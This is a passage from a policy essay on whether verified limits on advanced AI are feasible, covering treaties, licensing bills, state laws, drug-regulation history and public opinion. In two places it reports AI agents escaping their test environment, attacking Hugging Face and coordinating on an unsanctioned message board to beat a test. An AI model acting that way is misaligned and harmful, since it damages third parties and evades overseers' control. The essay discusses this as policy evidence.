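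Limits could also concentrate power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could together amend the agreement for everyone, and countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips. Governments would also track AI researchers, which an authoritarian state could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed them, perhaps as few as one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't explain why India or Brazil should accept rules that two other countries can rewrite without them.

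Rivals might also cheat. In Gan's example, the least monitoring that deters a rational government would still miss 68% of secret advances until it was too late. It deters cheating only because the expected gain from cheating is no greater than the gain from complying. A government that misjudged the odds, or cared much more about winning than Gan assumes, could cheat anyway and would probably succeed.

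Greater fear of AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to cheat. But if it discovers that a rival is cheating, it may fear a race too much to restart its own programme, and the rival may count on that. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the paper's own scenario, the threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. At the baseline monitoring cost, an agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

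Finally, limits that bind only one country may be worse than none. In one of Gan's simulations, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country cuts the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, if we ignore the follower country. But when the follower keeps racing, the same cap raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late in development and the follower catches up while its systems are least safe. These percentages come from assumptions, not measurements, but they give treaty supporters a reason to check whether a national rule would help if no other country adopted it.

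## Licensing and auditing of AI developers

A government that joined an AI treaty would need a way to stop its own developers from breaking it. One way is to require developers to have a licence, which a country could also do without a treaty. Most existing AI laws require much less, so supporters of licensing need to ask whether those laws make it more feasible.

### How a licence would work

Driving rules show how licensing differs from milder rules. The authorities learn from registration that a car exists, from an accident report that something went wrong, and from an inspection whether the brakes work. Only a licence requires drivers to show that they can drive before they take to the road.

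Suppose the law requires a licence for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Before starting, the company applies for a licence and describes the run and its safeguards. During and after training, government testers or approved private ones check whether the model can, for example, get around its developer's controls or help someone build a biological weapon. The licensing authority can refuse permission to train the model, to use it inside the company, or to release it. If the company goes ahead without permission, the authority can fine it, withdraw its other licences or prosecute its managers.

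A company that needs a licence has to wait until the authority is satisfied, while one subject only to audits or reporting rules can carry on until someone with the power to stop it finds a reason to do so.

### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include licences to release models or even to train them. Altman later changed his mind, and told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American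 leadership in AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal's next proposal was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would create a federal testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part could release its model even if it had done badly in every test.

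The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan with recommended licensing requirements within 360 days. Congress would therefore have testers and test results before it decided whether to require licences. The blog Chemical Facility Security News predicted in its *Review* (2025) of the bill that the scheme would certainly become active regulation. It also pointed out that the bill provides no new money, which makes the prediction less reliable.

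The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit.
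- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also hire an "independent verification organisation" to assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations but not the developers. These auditors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give auditors a reason to be strict, although the developers would still choose and pay them.

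The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under a licensing system the developer would have to justify going ahead.

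Two other features of the bill would weaken it as a basis for licensing. The first is its safety standard, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Some people would accept that gamble, but others would want a limit on the risk however large the benefits.

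Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to train models that match today's largest using less compute than the threshold, and the law wouldn't cover these new models.

Other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model.

- Anthropic's draft bill would require a federal judge's approval for any halt, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.
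- Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, this could work much like a licence.

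Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026, and bills still pending when the present Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At a Washington debate in December, none of the three panellists was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

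### The licence Anthropic needed in June

For 18 days in 2026, the United States required a licence for particular AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get one before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department ended the control on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

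The American government can already interrupt access to a model very quickly, at least when it can rely on export law, but it lacked a public procedure for doing so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government hadn't disclosed the order, and Anthropic had no published test to pass beforehand. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A licensing law would have to specify in advance which risks count and how low they must be.

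The FRONTIER Act would make this power more predictable but narrower. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders.

### What the law now requires

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

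Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a recall is much less useful once the developer has published the model's weights.

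American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

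New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an office to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the supply of auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct, and SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify models and give developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. That protection might encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make it harder for people harmed by a wrongly certified model to win compensation.

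In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company can ignore its auditor's findings, but it could still give auditors practice.

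The table compares what each of these would contribute to a licensing system.

| | Threshold | Auditors | Access to models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Commission staff or independent experts | Yes | Yes, but no approval before release |
| **California SB 53** | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for large firms | None | No | No |
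| **New York RAISE Act** | Similar to California's | None, but a new oversight office | No | No |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Covers frontier developers | Independent auditors from 2028 | For auditors, as far as the audit needs it | No |
| **White House accord** | Six companies that volunteered | External auditors | Depends on the company | No |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with three tiers | Licensed organisations | Yes, for verifiers of the largest developers | Yes, temporarily |

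### Whether federal action displaces the state laws

No federal statute has displaced the state laws on advanced AI. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes both moves and reports the view of the privacy group EPIC that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

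Federal pressure has worked in other ways, though. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

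Congress could override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand, with the federal rules as a minimum. She hadn't released the full text of her proposal by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

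### What a licensing system still lacks

The largest gap is the lack of a standard for refusing a license. At the December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He represents companies that may prefer a long delay, but his point is sound. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without knowing whether the plan is good, but a licensing authority has to decide whether the model is safe enough. To do that, it needs tests that predict how the model will behave when people use it.

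Officials also need to act earlier. The laws mostly concern models that developers have finished or are about to release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A licence that covered only release wouldn't have prevented that. Finally, no law in the table makes a developer wait for permission. Governments could build everything else and still lack this requirement, because imposing it takes a political decision as well as more expertise.

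### American drug approval, 1906 to 1962

The United States began regulating drugs with weak rules and later adopted something close to the licence described above. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the sale of adulterated and mislabelled medicines but didn't require manufacturers to test their products. The government had to find a bad product on the market and take the seller to court.

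Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled in Congress. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". It killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors tracked down most of the supply. The 1906 Act didn't prohibit selling a poisonous drug, so they could seize it only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

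Congress passed the stronger law the next year. It required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. They could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period.

In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. While the company waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. But the law restricted sales but not trials, so the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials and required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the agency's approval, however long it took.

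This history, especially its second step, supports the idea that a weak rule can prepare for a stronger one. Without the 1938 law, Kelsey would have had no application to review and no power to delay it. By 1962 the FDA had reviewers, files and more than 20 years of experience, so Congress could strengthen an existing procedure.

The first step is less encouraging, because Congress took 32 years after the 1906 law to require any safety evidence, and both major reforms followed a disaster. The weak law may have made legislators feel they had already dealt with the problem, or the industry may have blocked reform for other reasons. We can't tell which from the sequence of events, and this case covers only one industry in one country.

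This path is more dangerous for AI than for drugs because no one can recall published model weights, whereas inspectors could collect most of the elixir. If the first disaster could be irreversible, rules that become strict only afterward would come too late.

### Do weak rules prepare strong ones?

American AI law offers some evidence that they do. The FRONTIER Act reuses California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's draft also borrows from California's law. Later texts added provisions that California's law lacks, such as the audits in Illinois and the licensed verifiers and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

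But California's SB 53 may not have caused the stronger proposals. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Without SB 53, legislators might have proposed the same powers in different words. The law probably saved them drafting time, which is useful when a crisis makes them want to act quickly.

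Critics say weak rules satisfy the demand for regulation and protect large companies from competition. There is little sign that California's law satisfied that demand, since legislators in other states and in Congress kept proposing stricter rules after it passed. A weak rule can also do harm by becoming the standard that others have to match. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

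A federal ceiling would have the same effect in every state at once. Bullock called the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Supporters of licensing therefore have good reason to care whether a weak federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws. A floor would still let Illinois find out whether audits work, while a ceiling might lock in the weak standard by preventing the next state from trying anything stricter.

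The claim about large companies is harder to test because the laws are new. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act designed its spending thresholds to spare smaller firms, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A start-up that has spent $100 million on AI would need no audit, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. But Anthropic is helping to write rules for itself and its rivals, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and it could favour requirements it already meets.

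The entrenchment of large developers is a more serious worry under full licensing than under the weak rules that come first. If getting a licence costs $50 million, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends half. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug law, although others have attributed part of the fall to other causes. A government could reduce the burden on small developers by paying for the tests itself. This would also make the government the testers' client, so developers could no longer choose a lenient tester.

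## Public opinion as a changeable obstacle

Other people's motivation is a soft constraint, meaning that it can change. A legislator who turns down a licensing law may say that the public would never accept it. She could be right about current opinion, but that opinion could change within ten years.

American support for same-sex marriage rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, according to figures that Silva cites from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Interviewers asked whether people agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) gives a slightly lower figure for 1988, 11.6%, and reports 59.2% for 2016.

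Rosenfeld compared the change in views on same-sex marriage with trends in hundreds of other attitudes and found none that had moved further or faster. Views on abortion are more typical. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and in 2016 the figure was 43.9%. So a hostile public can change its mind, but same-sex marriage is a poor guide to how often that happens.

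### Turnover and changed minds

Some of the rise came from generational replacement, as older opponents died and younger supporters became adults. In 2017, 73% of millennials supported same-sex marriage, compared with 41% of people born between 1928 and 1945. But turnover is slow. If newcomers replace 2% of adults each year, and support is 73% among them and 41% among the people they replace, support rises by 0.64 percentage points a year (0.02 × 32), or about 17 points in 26 years. Even on these generous assumptions, turnover explains only about 40% of the 42-point rise between 1988 and 2014.

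Many people must therefore have changed their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, found that individual change did more than generational turnover to liberalise views of same-sex relationships between 2002 and 2018. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) also attributes most of the rise in support to a shift among people of all ages.

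To find out why people changed their minds, Lee and Mutz questioned the same 1,378 people in 2008, 2014 and 2016 for *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2018). Gaining a friend or relative they knew to be gay made people over 20 percentage points more likely to support full marriage rights. Becoming less religious and getting more education also increased support. Together, these changes account for about 4 points of the 13-point rise in support. Lee and Mutz found no sign that President Obama's leadership, Pope Francis's more supportive views or legalisation in people's own states had an effect.

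Campaigners can claim some of the credit, but these results don't show how much. Coming out was a personal decision, although activists had encouraged it for decades. Rosenfeld also points to Bill Clinton's promises during the 1992 presidential campaign, because opinion began to move in favour of gay rights that year. The unexplained 9 points in Lee and Mutz's study could be due to campaigns, television or something else.

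Experiments provide better evidence that deliberate persuasion can work. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

Personal contact might instead reduce support for AI limits. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the small group who use AI most often have very positive opinions of it. Enthusiasts may use it more, but familiarity could also make people less willing to restrict it. Leaders' statements may matter more than they did for marriage, since elite opinion tends to be persuasive where people have no experience of their own, and no one has experience of superintelligence.

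### Who needs the public's agreement

Whether hostile public opinion is a constraint depends on who has to act and how. Supporters of same-sex marriage lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, so voters were a serious obstacle for a campaign that had to win one.

A senator can vote for an unpopular bill. Silva accepts that the senator may lose her seat as a result, but regards this as a risk of the vote that doesn't make it any less feasible. The senator could still have a good reason to vote against the bill, because she can't vote for anything else once she loses her seat.

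Courts can act without majority public support. In 2008, same-sex marriage was legal in Massachusetts and Connecticut because of court rulings, although only 39% of Americans supported it. But the results may not last. In May 2008, California's Supreme Court allowed same-sex couples to marry, and that November voters banned same-sex marriage. An AI treaty would have to survive many elections, so public opinion may affect its stability more than its accessibility.

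### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Americans are much less hostile to limits on AI now than they were to same-sex marriage in 1988. The table below compares national polls of adults from 2025 and 2026.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness, published the first as *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). The second is from the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. The others come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), with figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

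| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 25 April–5 May 2025, 3,128 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
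| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Should AI development stop or slow down? | Slow down; very few want to stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

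Poll answers depend a lot on the alternatives offered. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite. In the CBS poll, taken the same week, most people thought the country must develop AI faster than China. Someone can consistently hold both views, but a campaigner on either side could quote one result and leave out the other.

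Combining survey answers can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes people who would allow superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban. "Slow down" could mean either an extra month of testing or an open-ended halt. In the Reuters/Ipsos sample, 32% were unsure about slowing down or didn't answer.

The parties have not yet divided sharply over AI. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. If younger people keep these views as they age, support for limits will gradually grow as they replace older generations.

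In the United States, then, "the public won't accept it" is a poor excuse for rejecting modest safety rules, though a much better one for refusing a complete halt.

### Support that changes no votes

Legislators can safely ignore a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. Suppose 700 of a legislator's 1,000 constituents want a licensing law and 200 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the law, backing it gains her 14 votes and loses her 20.

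Gun control is an example. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about 90% of Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. Four months later, a bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60.

AI had some influence on elections in 2026, when data centres featured in major races before the midterms. But someone who votes against a noisy data centre near her home isn't necessarily voting for limits on superintelligence. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, so neither can yet count on winning votes with it. Pollsters could measure more directly how much AI matters to voters by asking them whether they would reject an otherwise preferred candidate over that candidate's position on AI.

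### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of their test environment before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had shared messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

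Gilabert suggests that people are sometimes more open to deep political change in a crisis, because the existing order then threatens their own interests and falls short of principles they already hold. They may also be more willing to revise those principles. If this applies to the break-in, support for strict limits should have risen afterwards.

The evidence for such a rise is weak. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But both polls came after the attack, and if their samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. By September, people also had other reasons to worry, since AI executives had called for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning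 about human extinction.

Distrust of AI was also common before the attack. In 2025, two-thirds of Americans told Civiqs that they didn't trust AI to be safe. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had become less favorable that year after improving for two years, but a yearly comparison can't isolate the effect of one event. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) draws on interviews from 5 July to 1 August, so its overall results mix answers from before and after the attack.

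A better test would ask similar samples the same questions before and after the attack. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a baseline. The centre asked its core questions in February and March, and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended the day before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, so a third round could show whether opinion changed afterwards.

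Campaigners have already tested messages about AI risk that use the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that heard one narrative that began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to the break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with conservative and liberal men and women, but success in a focus group doesn't show that the incident changed national opinion.

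The break-in may also be a poor test of Gilabert's claim. His example is a deep economic crisis, which threatens people's livelihoods, whereas few Americans lost anything when agents attacked Hugging Face. The poisonings of 1937 are a closer match, and Congress strengthened drug regulation the following year. But Sandy Hook shows that even a terrible event with an obvious remedy may not lead to reform.

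People may also accept bad proposals during a crisis. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government broad new surveillance powers. Campaigners preparing an AI proposal should therefore give critics time to examine it before the next disaster.

### When people misjudge one another

A policy can be infeasible partly because people believe it is. Suppose that 70 of 100 legislators favour a licensing law, but each will say so publicly only if she expects at least half of the others to agree. If they all believe only 40 are in favour, the 70 stay silent, and their silence seems to confirm the belief. A secret ballot could make the law feasible immediately without changing anyone's opinion of it.

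People can greatly underestimate public support for a policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber surveyed 6,119 Americans about policies such as a carbon tax and the Green New Deal. Between 66% and 80% supported each policy, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% of Americans did.

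Politicians make similar mistakes. Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans by more than Democrats.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott's *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) reports an experiment with young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Learning the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%.

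Americans may misjudge support for AI limits too, but we can't infer from the climate results whether they do, or in which direction. Pollsters could find out by asking people for their own view and their guess about everyone else's. They should ask legislators as well, because a legislator who underestimates support may never introduce a bill. Correcting the guesses will help only if support is actually higher than people think.

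Experts can also discourage people from trying. Rosenfeld notes that many scholars thought same-sex marriage was so unlikely that pushing for it would be counterproductive. If every campaigner had followed their advice, legalization might have taken much longer to achieve.

### What the limits would cost people

People who would accept some sacrifice for a goal may withhold support if they don't know how large the sacrifice will be. Suppose an AI treaty would delay new models by two years but leave existing ones available. A woman who uses AI at work might accept that. But if she hears only that everyone must make sacrifices, she may fear losing the tools she already has and oppose the treaty. She may also want to know whether large companies will bear their share.

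Being vague about the burdens of a proposal can lose support, though campaigners may be tempted to do it because a specific burden gives opponents something to attack. People who support a proposal without knowing its burdens may withdraw their support once they learn them. They also can't properly agree to a burden that no one has described to them.

### Persuading people without manipulating them

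Changing people's minds isn't wrong in itself, or every political argument would be wrong. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator herself thinks they should meet. On this account, a campaigner who frightens people about AI isn't manipulating them if she thinks their fear fits the danger.

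She may therefore tell voters that hundreds of AI agents attacked a company, since this is true and relevant. She would be manipulating them if she implied that the agents wanted to hurt people when she knew they were trying to get past a test. The narrative from the focus groups could mislead voters more subtly. Voters who dislike data centres might support a limit on superintelligence because they think it will keep data centres out of their town. If the campaigner knows it won't, she should tell them.

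Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction and thinks a little deception is justified to prevent it could be wrong about the danger, and people she has deceived are less able to correct her estimate. Gilabert argues that people who will live with the consequences of a political decision should have a say in it and real opportunities to form clear opinions about it.

Citizens may also hear an honest case and refuse. How much their refusal should count depends partly on what they are refusing. Same-sex marriage mainly affected the couples themselves, so other people's disapproval was a weak reason to forbid it. Limits on AI would burden almost everyone, including patients who might benefit from faster medical research, so voters have a much stronger claim to decide.

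Supporters can reply that unrestricted AI also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, such as children and foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. This is a good reason to keep arguing after losing a vote, but it doesn't justify misleading voters or evading the legislature.

Some of the people who refuse may be right, so not every refusal should be treated as an obstacle to overcome. Gilabert thinks even principles of justice should stay open to revision, and the same should apply to a proposed AI treaty. Most people in the CBS poll thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. If voters reject a halt for that reason, its supporters should find out how much it would slow medical progress. An exemption for medical systems might answer the objection. But if losing treatments would do more harm than the halt would prevent, its supporters should drop the proposal.

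## Choosing which step to take first

A government that wants verified limits on AI could start by funding research, registering chips or passing a licensing law. It has too few officials and too little legislative time to do everything at once, and the step that does the most good this year might not bring the limits closer.

### A worse step that leads somewhere better

Gilabert illustrates the problem with a diagram of four situations. People start at P, the status quo. The best outcome is R, but from P they can move only to Q or S. S is better than Q in itself, but people can reach R only from Q. Someone who considers only what is immediately feasible will choose S, and may lose the chance of R.

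His example is about Celeste, the party leader who was worried about becoming corrupt. A less progressive party offers her an alliance for the coming election. If she joins now (S), the alliance will win and carry out some reforms, but the other party will dominate it and deeper reforms will become very unlikely. If she waits (Q), her party can keep growing and lead an alliance at the next election, when it could achieve much more.

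Gilabert gives no numbers, but some invented ones show what the choice depends on. Suppose S is worth 40, Q is worth 25 and R is worth 100, and that people who fail to get from Q to R stay at Q. If *p* is the chance of getting from Q to R, choosing Q is better on average when:

*100p + 25(1 − p) > 40, so p > 20%.*

Celeste should therefore wait if her chance of leading a reforming government later is better than one in five. But Gilabert adds that Q might also lead to a catastrophic outcome, T. Suppose that the chance of this is 10% and that T is worth −200. Then:

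*100p − (0.1 × 200) + 25(0.9 − p) > 40, so p > 50%.*

A fairly small risk of disaster therefore more than doubles the chance of success that Celeste needs.

It also matters whether she can change her mind. Suppose there is no risk of disaster, and if her party does badly at the next election she can still join the alliance, losing only 5 units of value through the delay. Failure would then leave her with 35 instead of 25, so waiting is better if her chance of success is above about 8%. Gilabert worries about the opposite case, path dependence, where Q may be more likely to perpetuate itself than to give way to R, perhaps because the people who do well under Q will defend it.

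A weak federal AI law that overrides stricter state laws might be another example of S, since it could make people safer now but lock in a weak standard.

### When no one knows the odds

If Celeste has no idea how likely she is to succeed, Gilabert suggests the two rules described earlier. "Maximin", for extremely high stakes, compares only the worst outcomes. In the example with the possible disaster, it selects S, because S is certain to be worth 40 and Q might be worth −200. "Maximax", for low stakes, compares only the best outcomes and selects Q.

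Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is. It would reject Q even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, so it is suitable only when people can't estimate the odds. It also doesn't automatically favour doing nothing. Gilabert points out that the status quo is uncertain too, and that failing to look for alternatives may be a choice of an uncertain path.

This makes maximin hard to use in the dispute over AI. Supporters of strict limits think the worst outcome of carrying on without them is human extinction. Some opponents think the worst outcome of strict limits is a permanent tyranny that controls the world's computers. Each side can use maximin to support its own conclusion, so they still have to argue about which outcome is worse and whether either is realistic.

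### Why closer to the ideal can be worse

When people can't reach an ideal, getting as close to it as they can may be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) explains the background to their theorem. Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. But Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents efficiency in one part of the economy, pursuing it everywhere else may not be best, so governments can't assume that they should make every market as competitive as possible.

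For example, suppose a monopoly pollutes a river and the government can't tax the pollution. The monopoly's high prices partly make up for the missing tax, because they reduce how much it sells and so how much it produces. Breaking up the monopoly would make the market more competitive, but the new firms might produce more and pollute more.

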